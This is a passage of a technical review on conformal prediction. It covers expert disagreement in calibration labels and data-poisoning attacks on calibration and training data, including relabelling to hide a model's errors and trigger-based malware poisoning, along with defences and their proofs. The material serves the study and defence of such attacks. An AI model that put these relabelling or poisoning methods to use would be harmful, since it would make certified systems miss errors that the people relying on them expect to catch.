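| Several draws, highest p-value | 1−α | Larger sets |

The variant with an extra split sets aside N calibration examples, which must be drawn independently, to estimate how the average p-values are distributed. It then adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which is 7.3 percentage points when N = 500 and δ = 1%. With that margin, the method can exclude a label at α = 10% only if its average p-value is among the lowest 2.7%, and it can't exclude any label at α = 5%. To exclude any at α = 1%, it would need N to be more than 26,000.

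In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) had too few labelled images for an extra split, so they used the highest p-value across rounds. This is the same as merging the prediction sets from all the rounds. The merged set contains the set from any single round, which already has coverage of 1−α, so the guarantee holds.

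### The skin-condition study

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 dermatology cases, with up to six photographs per case and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists often disagreed about the diagnosis. In 72.6% of cases, the classifier's three most probable conditions included the one chosen by vote, so they set a coverage target of 73% to match.

After calibration on voted labels, the sets contained the voted condition about 73% of the time, but their aggregated coverage, the chance that they contain a condition drawn at random from the dermatologists' combined opinions, was only 62%. Some sets left out conditions that experts had considered plausible, including melanoma.

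Monte Carlo calibration with ten draws per case raised aggregated coverage to 73% on average over 100 random splits. Voted coverage rose by about as much, which put it well above the target. The average prediction set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

The 11-point shortfall is strong evidence that voting can hide disagreement, but the study does not show that the repaired sets are safe for clinical use. An error rate of 27% is high, and at that target the proven coverage with ten draws is only 46%. The guarantee is also still an average over cases, so a set can leave out half of the opinions on an ambiguous case.

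The method also reproduces any habits that the annotators share. For the radio galaxies, Walls and colleagues invited 14 astronomers to label 1,256 images, and eight responded. Together with the original labels, their responses gave an average of 4.7 opinions per image. Several astronomers reported defaulting to one particular class when an image was too blurred to tell. Walls and colleagues drew 100 labels per image from these opinions, but repeated draws cannot show what other astronomers would have said or correct a shared default. They concluded that the difficulty of collecting such expert labels severely limits the method in their field.

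### Confidence scores fitted to votes

Labels chosen by majority vote cause a similar problem for confidence scores, which many systems use without any prediction set. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers adjust these scores to match majority votes.

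In a synthetic example, one of three groups of inputs had a 70–30 split of opinion, so its voted label was always the same. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes. The gap grew from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the distribution of opinion, but a developer with only voted test labels would have seen an improvement.

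Fitting the scores to the distribution of opinion instead reduced the gap by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling on four benchmarks, two with simulated annotators. Temperature scaling worked as well with one randomly drawn annotation per example as with the full distribution. Tao and colleagues do not give coverage guarantees. Badly calibrated scores do not invalidate conformal prediction, but a system that acts whenever its confidence exceeds 90% is not protected from them.

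### Predicting the distribution of opinion

A prediction set of labels cannot show whether experts split 6–4 or 9–1. Some methods therefore output a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the labels. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) treats the distribution of expert opinion on an example as that example's label. One of its scores is the total variation distance between this distribution and the model's prediction. The threshold comes from the ranked calibration scores as usual, and the output contains every distribution closer to the prediction than the threshold.

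Suppose the model gives probabilities of 70% for benign, 25% for atypical and 5% for malignant, and the distance threshold is 0.20. The output includes the 6–4 split between benign and atypical, which is 0.15 from the model's probabilities, but excludes unanimous agreement on "benign", which is 0.30 away.

If the calibration distributions are the true ones, the output contains the true distribution for a new example with probability at least 1−α. Javanmardi and colleagues confirmed this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. With fewer annotators, the observed label shares are only estimates, so the guarantee covers the distribution that a similarly small panel would produce.

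To extend the guarantee to the true distribution, the theorem requires that, for every input, the scores of the true and observed distributions differ by less than a tolerance with probability at least 1−δ. The developer calibrates at (α−δ)/(1−δ) instead of α and then adds the tolerance to the threshold. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the stricter target is 5.3%.

The tolerance can be large. If experts in general are split 60–40 on an image, the split in a panel of ten will be within 20 points of that only 90% of the time. For δ = 5%, a safe tolerance for that image is just over 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding it would make most outputs uninformative. With 100 annotators, about 0.1 is enough. Javanmardi and colleagues leave open how to choose the tolerance in practice.

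Simulations with 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per example suggest that it is often unnecessary. In almost all cases, the outputs met the 90% target for containing the true distribution, even with a single label. An estimate from few labels tends to be further from the model's prediction than the true distribution is, which raises the threshold. Random labelling mistakes create the same safety margin, but a bias shared by all annotators could remove it.

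Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, turn such a set of distributions back into a set of labels. They choose the smallest set of labels with a probability of at least 1−δ under every one of those distributions. This label set contains a label drawn from the distribution of opinion with probability at least (1−α)(1−δ), or 90.25% if α and δ are both 5%. The proof assumes that the calibration distributions are accurate.

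Caprio and colleagues made a correction after publication that matters to anyone who uses the region to rule out a diagnosis. Suppose α is 5%, and a doctor rules out "malignant" whenever every distribution in the region gives it a probability of at most 5%. The chance that the doctor rules out "malignant" and the label is "malignant" is at most 9.75%. The limit would be 5% only if the region always contained the right distribution.

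Their region also cannot show that an image is ambiguous. It scores each distribution by the average of the labels' scores, weighted by that distribution, and this average is lowest when all the weight is on the model's top-ranked label. Every non-empty region therefore includes complete agreement on that label. In both dermatology examples the paper analyses, the region included certainty that the risk was medium. Javanmardi and colleagues' distance score does not have this limitation.

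*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) considers annotators who give only limits on the probabilities, such as "at least 60% benign". Its guarantees likewise require these limits to hold for the true distribution.

### When annotators list several candidates

An annotator who is unsure may also write "benign or atypical", meaning that one of the two is right. Unlike the split panel, this case assumes a single true label, but the calibration data do not show which candidate it is. *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data* (Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing a score for such a list of candidate labels.

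Taking the highest score among the candidate labels keeps coverage at 1−α or higher, because the true label is on the list and so the threshold cannot be lower than the one from true labels. But the sets become very large. On a dataset of bird recordings, every set contained all 13 classes, and on news photographs the average set contained 123 of 219.

Taking the lowest score, which belongs to the candidate the model ranks highest, gives no coverage guarantee. This can create a hidden error whenever the model ranks a wrong candidate highest. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 63% to 90% across the experiments. Averaging the candidates' scores gave small sets but also fell short of the target on several datasets, with 66% coverage on the worst.

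Gong, Bisht and Xu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Partial Label Learning*, nevertheless claim a guarantee for calibration on the candidate label the model scores highest. Their theorem puts coverage between 1−α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1) + ε. The proof treats the chosen label as the true label with random flips at rate ε. But the mistakes are not random, because the model chooses the label, and the 2023 experiments show how much this can lower coverage.

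Their results also point to the problem. As the chance of adding each wrong label to the list rose from 10% to 90%, one model's average prediction set on CIFAR-10 shrank from 2.96 classes to 1.06. Vaguer labels should not make a model look more reliable, but they do here because a list of nearly every class almost always includes the model's first choice, so calibration compares the model with itself. The tables give set sizes but not coverage.

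### Noise to remove or information to keep

One side of the dispute attributes disagreement to individual errors. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) includes a standard model of this kind, in which each annotator independently reports a hidden true label with some error rate. If two annotators are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they disagree on 18% of examples. Taking the majority label of five such annotators reduces the error rate to less than 1%, but using the label of one annotator chosen at random leaves it at 10%.

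*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) applies this view to medical images. Its method merges several annotators' outlines into one estimate of the true outline and uses conformal prediction to mark uncertain places for expert review. On artificial test images, with a target of 95% coverage, the method achieved 95.3% and marked 16.8% of the image volume.

Others hold that deciding a label by vote discards real information. Tao and colleagues describe expert disagreement as a property of the task that a better labelling procedure would not remove. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, computes a separate score for each annotator's judgement of each item to identify which annotators a model disagrees with.

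The vote counts give some evidence about whether experts disagree because of error or because the example is ambiguous. If ten annotators each err independently 10% of the time, exactly four should be wrong on only 1.1% of examples, so frequent 6–4 splits rule out that model. They don't prove ambiguity, because images so blurred that every expert has a 40% chance of error would give the same splits. Distinguishing the two takes evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy. When available, that evidence provides a better calibration label than either the vote or the opinion of a randomly chosen expert.

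The method of combining raters' labels can decide whether a system gets a certificate. Suppose raters check 299 outputs of a language model, and three in ten raters consider each output harmful. Under majority vote there are no failures, and the exact binomial test certifies a failure rate below 1%. Using one randomly chosen rater per output would give about 90 failures, too many to certify that rate. The majority-vote certificate is correct if the raters who objected were mistaken, but if they had reasonable grounds, it leaves out the objections of 30% of the raters.

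A guarantee for a random expert may not hold for every expert. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration on pooled data is valid only for the mixture of sources. With ten experts as the sources, 90% coverage overall could still mean that one expert's labels are never covered. A developer can guarantee at least 90% coverage for each expert by computing a threshold from each expert's labels and using the highest. Every expert then has to label a full calibration set, and the expert whose labels fit the model worst determines the size of all the prediction sets.

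## What can someone who controls a few calibration labels achieve?

Someone who knows which examples the model gets wrong and changes m of the n calibration labels can raise the expected error rate by about m/n, the most that the total-variation bound allows. If the calibration set is small or the target is strict, changing a single label can double the error rate, while the error rate recorded during calibration will still match the target.

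### Aims and access

An attacker who wants a poor system to pass certification will try to lower the threshold, which shrinks the prediction sets and makes them miss the true label more often than the certificate allows. If the goal is instead to make people abandon the system, the attacker will try to raise the threshold until the sets contain nearly every label. Others may want to change the result only for certain inputs, such as one family of malicious programs.

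Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, formally model the first aim. The attacker may relabel up to a fixed number of calibration examples in any way and chooses the changes that reduce coverage the most. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also let the attacker insert and delete examples in both the training and the calibration data. They judge each prediction set separately, so an attack succeeds if it adds even one label to a set or removes one from it.

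By that standard, the nine photographs from the first section are easy to attack. The threshold was 0.70, and the new photograph's scores were 0.45 for benign, 0.68 for atypical and 0.87 for malignant. Relabelling one badly fitting example lowers the threshold to 0.47, which removes "atypical". Relabelling a second lowers it to 0.35, which leaves the set empty. Giving one example a worse-fitting label instead raises the threshold to 0.90, which adds "malignant". But the same threshold applies to every future photograph, so an attacker who controls only calibration labels cannot change one patient's result and leave all others alone.

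An attacker could be a labelling contractor or crowd worker who assigns labels, a contributor who adds examples to a public dataset, or a user of a deployed system who sends false feedback that the developer later uses for calibration. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a developer who retrains on recent files from platforms where anyone can upload software.

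An attacker who controls a few calibration labels can achieve much more if they can tell which examples fit the model badly. If they cannot query the model, they can train a substitute on similar data to find these examples. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the attacker has 10% of the original training data to do this.

### How far the threshold moves

Let k be the rank of the threshold among the n calibration scores, and assume there are no ties. The attacker picks m examples that rank above k−m and gives each a label to which the model assigns very high probability, so that its new score falls below the (k−m)-th lowest clean score.

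The k lowest scores now consist of the m altered ones and the k−m lowest clean ones. The threshold is the highest of these, so it has moved from rank k to rank k−m of the clean scores. By the ranking argument from the first section, the expected coverage is now

(k−m)/(n+1).

No other choice of m labels can lower it further, because changing one score moves the threshold by at most one rank.

With n = 1,000 and α = 10%, the threshold is at rank 901. Changing 50 labels moves it to rank 851, and expected coverage falls from 90.0% to 85.0%.

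The formula requires each altered example to have some label with a low enough score. If the model is confidently wrong, the label it predicts meets this requirement. But if the model spreads its probability over many classes, even the most likely class may score too high, and the attack has less effect. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore compute the exact worst case for a given calibration set by solving an optimisation problem.

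An attacker can raise the threshold in the same way, by giving well-fitting examples labels to which the model assigns very low probability. Changing m labels like this moves the threshold to rank k+m of the clean scores. Once m reaches n+1−k (100 labels in the example), the prediction sets can become too large to be useful.

The same ranking argument works for other kinds of access. The table gives the expected coverage after 50 changes to a set of 1,000 examples with α = 10%.

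| Change | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel 50 chosen examples | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Delete 50 chosen examples | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Insert 50 examples | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| Relabel 50 examples picked at random | 89.5% | 94.7% |

Deleting badly fitting examples hides errors almost as well as relabelling them. Inserting examples is much less effective, because each one also enlarges the calibration set and so moves the threshold's rank up by 0.9 places. An uploader would need to add 500 easy examples to match the effect of changing 50 labels. But all 500 could have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

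The last row applies to a contractor who receives a random share of the examples. Under the Huber limit, a contractor who labels a tenth of them can raise the expected error rate from 10% to 11.1%, and about 11 changed labels are enough to do so. A contractor who labels half of them can raise it to 20%. These limits do not hold if annotators may choose which examples to label, since they can then look for the ones the model gets wrong.

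### Why small sets and strict targets are the most exposed

Without an attack, the expected error rate is (n+1−k)/(n+1). Changing m labels raises it to (n+1−k+m)/(n+1), so an attacker can double it by changing n+1−k labels, which is α(n+1) rounded down.

| Calibration examples | Labels that double a 10% error rate | A 1% error rate | A 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | No finite threshold |
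| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With n = 100 and α = 1%, the threshold is the largest of the 100 scores. If someone relabels the example with that score, the threshold drops to the second-largest score, and the expected error rate rises from 1/101 to 2/101, or from about 1% to 2%. The chance that the threshold's true error rate exceeds 2% rises from 13% to 40%.

The same numbers of labels are enough to make the prediction sets useless. If a developer has 100 examples and a 1% target, a single label can therefore cause either outcome.

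A large dataset may still contain small calibration sets if the developer sets a separate threshold for each class. A rare tumour, for example, might have only 100 examples among 10,000 photographs. Relabelling the worst-fitting example as another class leaves 99, and at α = 1% this lowers the tumour's threshold from the largest of the original 100 scores to the second-largest. The expected error rate for that class doubles, while the overall error rate hardly changes.

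More calibration examples help against an attacker who can change a fixed number of labels. They don't help if the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, as a contractor might, because the number they can change then grows with the dataset.

Binomial tests are just as vulnerable. A system that fails on 2% of cases typically fails about 6 times in 299. If someone relabels those 6 failures as passes, the developer can certify a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

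### The first dedicated poisoning attack

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the first data-poisoning attack designed specifically for conformal prediction. Earlier studies looked at attacks on the test inputs. The new attack adds slightly altered images to the training data and leaves the calibration labels alone. The aim is to make the model too confident or too unsure about chosen inputs, without changing its answers.

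In the main setting, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, training process or training data, and can only add a limited number of images. The attacker trains a comparable model on a similar dataset and uses it to work out which small changes to the images would have the desired effect. Each pixel value may change by at most 16 out of 255.

The researchers tested the attack on three datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They calibrated for 90% coverage and poisoned between 0.5% and 8% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, with 2% poisoned, the target images' prediction sets shrank by 48%, from an average of 2.0 classes to just over one. With a different score, they shrank by 54%, from 2.84 classes to about 1.3. When the researchers added random noise to the images instead, the sets shrank by less than 32%.

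Li and colleagues then tried three existing defences:

- MaxUp trains the model on the hardest of several randomly altered copies of each image.
- Adversarial poisoning trains it on images that the developer has deliberately poisoned.
- EPIC looks for training examples with an unusual effect on the model and removes them.

Without a defence, the sets shrank by 46–54% across four conformal methods. With one of the defences, they still shrank by 24–49%.

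The certified error rate still holds on average under this attack because the calibration data are clean, and the measured coverage was close to that of an unpoisoned model. The attack was also designed to keep the model's answers correct. But it removes the warning that the model is uncertain, so a doctor who gives extra attention to scans with several possible diagnoses would see only one diagnosis and move on.

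### Attacks without false labels

Later attacks also use data that would pass a label check. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits privacy laws that let people have their data deleted. The attacker poses as an ordinary data provider and asks the developer to remove chosen training examples from the model. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the target images from 10% to 34%, whereas deleting random examples left it unchanged. The same method enlarged conformal prediction sets for photographs of skin lesions.

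Yang and colleagues attack a malware classifier and a drift detector, which picks out files that differ from the training data so that analysts can inspect them. One of the two detectors they attack uses p-values from conformal prediction. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, a fixed pattern of small changes, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The analysts label every program correctly, but the retrained classifier associates the trigger with harmless software.

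The highest success rates overstate the effect of the poisoning itself. With large triggers, nearly all malware passed as harmless with or without poisoning. With a small trigger on Android programs, 72% of malware fooled the original classifier and 88% fooled one trained with 4,000 poisoned files.

The malware must also avoid being among the 500 files that the analysts inspect. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful at this. Some of the detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file and then reconstructs it. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder has to place them further apart. This moves files with the trigger away from typical harmless software, so they look unusual.

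### Systems that learn from their own decisions

A system that recalibrates after deployment gives attackers repeated access. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) study attackers who control only the report of whether each prediction set contained the true label. The standard method raises the threshold by η(1−α) after a reported miss and lowers it by ηα after a reported hit, where η is the step size. With α = 10%, reporting a miss as a hit turns a rise of 0.9η into a fall of 0.1η.

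If false reports hide misses in 2% of rounds and there are no other false reports, the long-run error rate provably differs from its target by at most 2.2 percentage points. Hidden misses account for 2 points of that limit, and possible drift in the threshold accounts for the other 0.2.

Random false reports had the opposite effect in their experiment with photographs. They raised coverage above 90% and enlarged the sets, as random labelling mistakes usually do. An attacker who wants to hide errors would therefore falsify only the misses.

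The system can also corrupt its own calibration data without an attacker. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers systems that learn the true label only if the prediction set contained it. Suppose a developer calibrates such a system for 90% coverage, then recalibrates on the cases whose labels became known. All of these cases have scores at or below the old threshold, so their 90th percentile is the 81st percentile of all cases. After four recalibrations, coverage falls to 59%, although each round appears to meet the 90% target.

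*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a theory of a similar feedback loop. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that do not resemble the normal data. Some detectors keep a bank of suspected outliers, add the most unusual inputs from each batch to it, and compare later inputs with the bank. Nobody checks these additions, so the detector in effect labels its own reference data.

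Let ρ be the share of the bank that is really normal data. In the experiments, the share of wrong additions was close to a + bρ, where a is the rate of mistakes with a clean bank and b measures how strongly earlier mistakes lead to new ones. The bank settles where the two shares are equal, at

ρ = a/(1−b),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. With a = 5% and b = 0.5, the bank would settle at 10% wrong entries. The measured values were about 5% and 0.95, which puts the balance close to 100%.

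Balachandran tested this on 96 combinations of models and datasets, including photographs, texts and scanned documents. When outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the inputs, more than 90% of the bank was normal data. Updating lowered the chance that the detector ranked a random outlier above a random normal input by an average of 16 percentage points. In a repeat with new random seeds, the drop was 11 points.

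The problem was worse when outliers were rare. These detectors add a fixed share of every batch, so when a batch contains no outliers, every addition is a mistake. The poisoned detectors then flagged almost nothing, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

The proposed solution is to judge each addition against a fixed reserve of known normal examples, never against the bank. With this check, at most 11.1% of the bank was wrong in the 4,800 standard test runs. The theory limits the rate of wrong additions even if an attacker chooses the outliers, as long as the normal inputs still resemble the reserve. However, the protected bank did not improve detection, so the simplest way to avoid self-poisoning is not to update it at all.

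But a fixed threshold can become outdated. In the same experiments, a threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 19.4% because the normal data had changed. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data cannot always distinguish such a change from contamination. If outliers make up 5% of inputs and look like unusual normal data, any label-free method that keeps false alarms at 10% under a change in the normal data can catch at most 69% of the outliers. This limit does not apply to methods that have trusted labels.

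### Why hidden errors are hard to notice

An attacker can hide a model's errors by changing labels to agree with its predictions. The altered examples then have some of the lowest scores in the calibration set. Developers looking for bad labels usually start with those that disagree with the model, so they would check the altered ones last. If the attacker chooses ambiguous images, a reviewer may even find the new labels reasonable.

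The summary figures look normal too. With 1,000 examples and α = 10%, exactly 99 scores lie above the threshold both before and after the attack, because the calibration rule fixes that number. The only visible change is smaller prediction sets, which a developer would expect from a better model.

Automatic cleaning can raise the error rate. With 1,000 correctly labelled examples and α = 1%, discarding the ten worst-fitting ones as suspicious raises the expected error rate from 1% to 1.9%. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* warns that label-based filters can distort a clean calibration set in this way. Its analysis assumes that the contamination does not depend on the filter, but a real attacker could adapt to the filter.

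All of these studies simulate their attacks, and none reports a real case of someone poisoning a calibration set. Li and colleagues mention attacks on real systems only as a possibility. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a developer whose test labels came from the same source as the calibration labels would probably not have noticed one.

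## Which defences come with a proof, and what do they cost?

If an attacker changed at most m of the n calibration labels, the developer can restore the guarantee of at least 1−α coverage by setting the threshold m ranks higher than usual. More complex defences certify individual prediction sets or handle dishonest partners, but they need more data and stronger assumptions, and one of the published proofs has a gap.

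### Moving the threshold up by m ranks

Let k be the usual rank of the threshold and q the threshold that clean labels would give. Fewer than k clean scores lie below q. Changing m labels can bring at most m more scores below q, so the recorded score at rank k+m is at least q.

Every prediction set therefore contains all the labels it would contain after ordinary calibration on clean labels. The ordinary guarantee still holds, without any assumption about which labels the attacker changed or why.

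In the first section's example of nine photographs, the threshold was the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and relabelling one badly fitting photograph lowered it to 0.47. A developer who allows for one changed label uses the highest of the nine recorded scores instead. After the attack, that score is 0.70 or 0.90, depending on which photograph the attacker relabelled. Without an attack, it is 0.90, and the new photograph's set grows from "benign" and "atypical" to all three labels.

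The same margin covers examples that an attacker adds or deletes, because each of these also moves the threshold by at most one rank. It carries over to the other certificates as well:

- In conformal risk control with a loss of at most B, m changed labels can hide a total loss of at most mB. The developer adds mB/(n+1) to the left-hand side of the calibration condition.
- In an exact binomial test, the developer counts m more failures than the record shows. Certifying a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence with no recorded failures takes 299 cases if all marks are right, 473 if one may be wrong and 1,049 if five may be.

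The method stops working when rank k+m exceeds n, because no calibration score has that rank. With n = 1,000 and α = 10%, k is 901, so the developer can allow for up to 99 changes. With n = 100 and α = 1%, k is 100, so the developer cannot allow for any. The largest possible m is always one less than the number of changes that would double the error rate of an undefended system. To allow for ten changes at α = 1%, a developer needs at least 1,099 examples. A developer who sets a separate threshold for each class needs this many examples in every class.

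The extra margin reduces precision. It also helps an attacker who wants to raise the threshold until the prediction sets are useless, because a developer who has already raised the threshold leaves fewer ranks for the attacker to cross. The table shows this for n = 1,000 and α = 10%.

| Changes the developer allows for | Expected coverage if there was no attack | Changes that can make the sets useless |
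|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 100 |
| 10 | 91.0% | 90 |
| 50 | 95.0% | 50 |
| 99 | 99.9% | 1 |

If the attacker can change 50 labels and the developer allows for all 50, coverage still holds, but the prediction sets may contain every label. With 49 or fewer changes, the threshold stays within the range of the unaltered examples' scores, whatever the attacker does.

### Searching through the possible relabellings

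The rank margin allows for a changed label whose original score was arbitrarily high. Zargarbashi and colleagues use only scores that the example could have had. A photograph with three possible labels has three possible scores, including the clean one.

The method considers every relabelling that differs from the recorded labels in at most m places, and takes the highest threshold that any of them gives. The clean labelling is one of the candidates, so the result cannot be lower than the clean threshold. The search is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pair of example and class has a variable that is 1 if the example gets that class and 0 otherwise. A standard solver takes a few minutes on a small calibration set.

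With the most common score, one minus the model's probability for the label, the search rarely improves on the rank margin. With K classes, the least likely label has a probability of at most 1/K, so every example has some label that scores at least 1−1/K. If the recorded score at rank k+m is no higher than that, the worst relabelling gives m low-scoring examples their least likely labels, which moves the threshold to exactly rank k+m. With ten classes, the two methods therefore agree whenever that recorded score is 0.9 or less. The search would help more if the developer could rule out some labels for each example, for instance because annotators only confuse neighbouring grades of a tumour.

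A count can replace the solver. For each threshold t, the developer counts the examples that already score at least t, then adds up to m others that would score at least t under a different label. The threshold is possible if the total is at least n+1−k. The developer then picks the highest t that passes this test.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested budgets of one and two changed labels on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target, averaging the results over 100 random calibration sets. Across their experiments, calibration sets generally contained 100 to 150 examples.

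| Labels changed | Coverage after attack, no defence | Coverage after attack, with defence | Coverage with defence, clean labels | Average set size with defence, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

The sets grew by 12% when the defence allowed for one changed label and by 15% when it allowed for two. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that protecting against a few changed labels barely enlarges the sets. The small increase from one label to two supports this, but protecting against the first label enlarged the sets more. By the ranking argument, each changed label should lower coverage by at most one percentage point in a calibration set of this size, but the first change lowered undefended coverage by 2.5 points. A difference in how the program rounds the rank could explain the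 extra loss.

The ranking argument also applies to larger budgets, which the experiment does not test. The loss of coverage depends on m/n, so a budget of two labels among 100 examples reduces coverage about as much as a budget of 20 among 1,000.

The paper also includes a defence against attackers who alter calibration images instead of labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues average each score over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how much a small alteration can change it. The sets contained an average of 1.84 of the ten classes when the defence allowed for slight alterations to three images, and 3.17 when it allowed for slight alterations to all of them. Allowing for alterations about twice as large to all images raised the average to 7.32. Protection against changed labels does not need this averaging, because the developer can calculate the score of every possible label directly.

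### Voting among separate calibration sets

The rank margin guarantees that no prediction set is too small, but an attacker can still make some of them larger. The reliable prediction sets of Scholten and Günnemann are meant to protect each set against gaining labels as well as losing them. They come from a vote:

1. Divide the calibration examples into parts by a fixed calculation on each image, such as the sum of its pixel values. A changed label then cannot move an image to another part, and neither can a change in the order of the data.
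2. Compute a separate threshold from each part, always with the same α.
3. For a new input, count how many parts would admit each label.
4. Keep the labels that have enough votes.

The defence sets the number of votes a label needs by treating the votes for the true label as independent, each with a 90% chance of being in favour when α is 10%. With ten parts, the true label then has a 7.0% chance of getting seven or fewer votes, which is below α, and a 26.4% chance of getting eight or fewer, which is above α. A label therefore needs at least eight votes.

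One changed example affects only one part. A label that all ten parts admit can lose two votes and still have the eight it needs, so an attacker has to corrupt three parts to remove it. Adding a label that no part admits takes eight corrupted parts. A label with exactly eight votes can be removed by corrupting just one. The developer can therefore count the votes for each input and certify the sets in which every label would keep at least eight votes after an attack.

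These certificates start from the votes on clean data, but a developer who suspects an attack has only the recorded data. On recorded data, each of the two checks rules out the opposite change. If every label in the observed set has at least r votes more than it needs, an attacker who changed r examples cannot have added any of them. To rule out a removed label, the developer has to check that every label outside the set would stay outside with r more votes.

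Each part needs at least 1/α − 1 examples for a finite threshold (9 at α = 10% and 99 at α = 1%), plus one for each example an attacker might delete. Ten parts at α = 1% therefore need at least 990 examples. They also give less protection than at α = 10%, because a label needs nine votes, so an attacker can remove a unanimous label by corrupting two parts. With the same 990 examples, the rank margin keeps average coverage at 99% after up to eight changes.

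### What the certificates covered

Scholten and Günnemann calibrated on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 9,000, with a 90% target. They trained five models and tried five random calibration sets for each.

| Data at risk | Separate parts | Coverage | Average set size | Certified sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 for calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93% cannot lose a label after 4 changes; over 87% cannot gain one after 15 |
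| Training | 100 for training | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34% cannot lose a label after 4 changes |
| Both | 100 for training, 40 for calibration | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31% cannot lose a label after 3 changes to each |

Some certificates in the first row have little value. The sets averaged 0.94 labels, so at least 6% of them were empty. By the paper's definition, an empty set is always protected against losing a label, so these sets can count towards the 93%. More generally, the certificate compares a set with the one that clean data would have produced, but does not establish that either contains the true label.

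To protect against poisoned training data, the method trains a separate classifier on each of 100 parts of the training set and bases each label's score on how many classifiers choose it. Training them all took no longer than training a single classifier on all the data, because each part is small. But each classifier learns from only a hundredth of the examples, so the average prediction set grew to more than three classes.

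The loss is greater on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, splitting the training data into ten parts reduced the accuracy of each classifier from at least 70% to about 30%, and the prediction sets contained more than 42 of the 100 classes on average. Starting from classifiers pretrained on a much larger image collection reduced that average to about 18 classes, even with 100 parts. However, the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data, so an attacker who poisoned the larger collection could still affect the result.

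### Does the vote keep its promised coverage?

The vote is supposed to cover at least 90% of true labels when there is no attack, but the proof wrongly treats the votes as independent on the grounds that the parts have no examples in common. All the votes are about the same new example, so if its true label fits the model unusually badly, most of them will go against it together.

The vote is equivalent to a single threshold because every part uses the same score. A label gets at least eight of ten votes exactly when its score is no higher than the third-lowest of the ten thresholds. The ranking argument gives the average coverage of this threshold.

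With ten parts of nine examples each, α = 10% and no ties, each part's threshold is the highest of its nine scores, and each part alone covers 90% of true labels. If u is the percentile of the new example's true label among all clean scores, a part rejects that label when all nine of its scores are lower, which has probability u⁹. Given u, the votes are independent, so the chance of at most two rejections is a binomial probability. Averaging it over all u between 0 and 1 gives coverage of 85.5%, which contradicts the theorem's guarantee of at least 90%.

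Larger parts reduce the shortfall but don't remove it. Ten parts of 99 examples each give about 88% coverage. The published experiments nevertheless show 90.2% coverage with 22 parts, possibly because the paper's formula can place each part's threshold one rank higher than the standard rule does, which matters in parts of about 45 examples.

The error does not affect the certificates against attacks, which depend only on counting votes. A developer can easily correct it by calculating the true coverage in advance from the sizes of the parts and lowering the number of votes required. With ten parts of nine examples each, requiring six votes instead of eight gives 91.1% coverage. A unanimous label then survives four corrupted parts instead of two, but an attacker needs to corrupt only six parts instead of eight to add a label that no part admits.

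### Is the vote better than one threshold?

If only the calibration data are at risk, an ordinary threshold may protect more sets than the vote can certify. With 1,000 examples, four changes move the threshold by at most four ranks. A set can lose a label only if that label's score lies in this range, and the true label of a new image has about a 0.4% chance of falling there.

Wrong labels can also lie there, but the voted sets in the experiment contained only about 0.04 wrong labels on average, and ordinary sets at the same coverage should be similar. An ordinary threshold would probably have left about 99% of the sets unchanged or larger after four changes, compared with the 93% that the vote certified. The certified figure is lower because the certificate counts a part with one changed example as fully controlled by the attacker, although a single change moves that part's threshold by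 only one rank.

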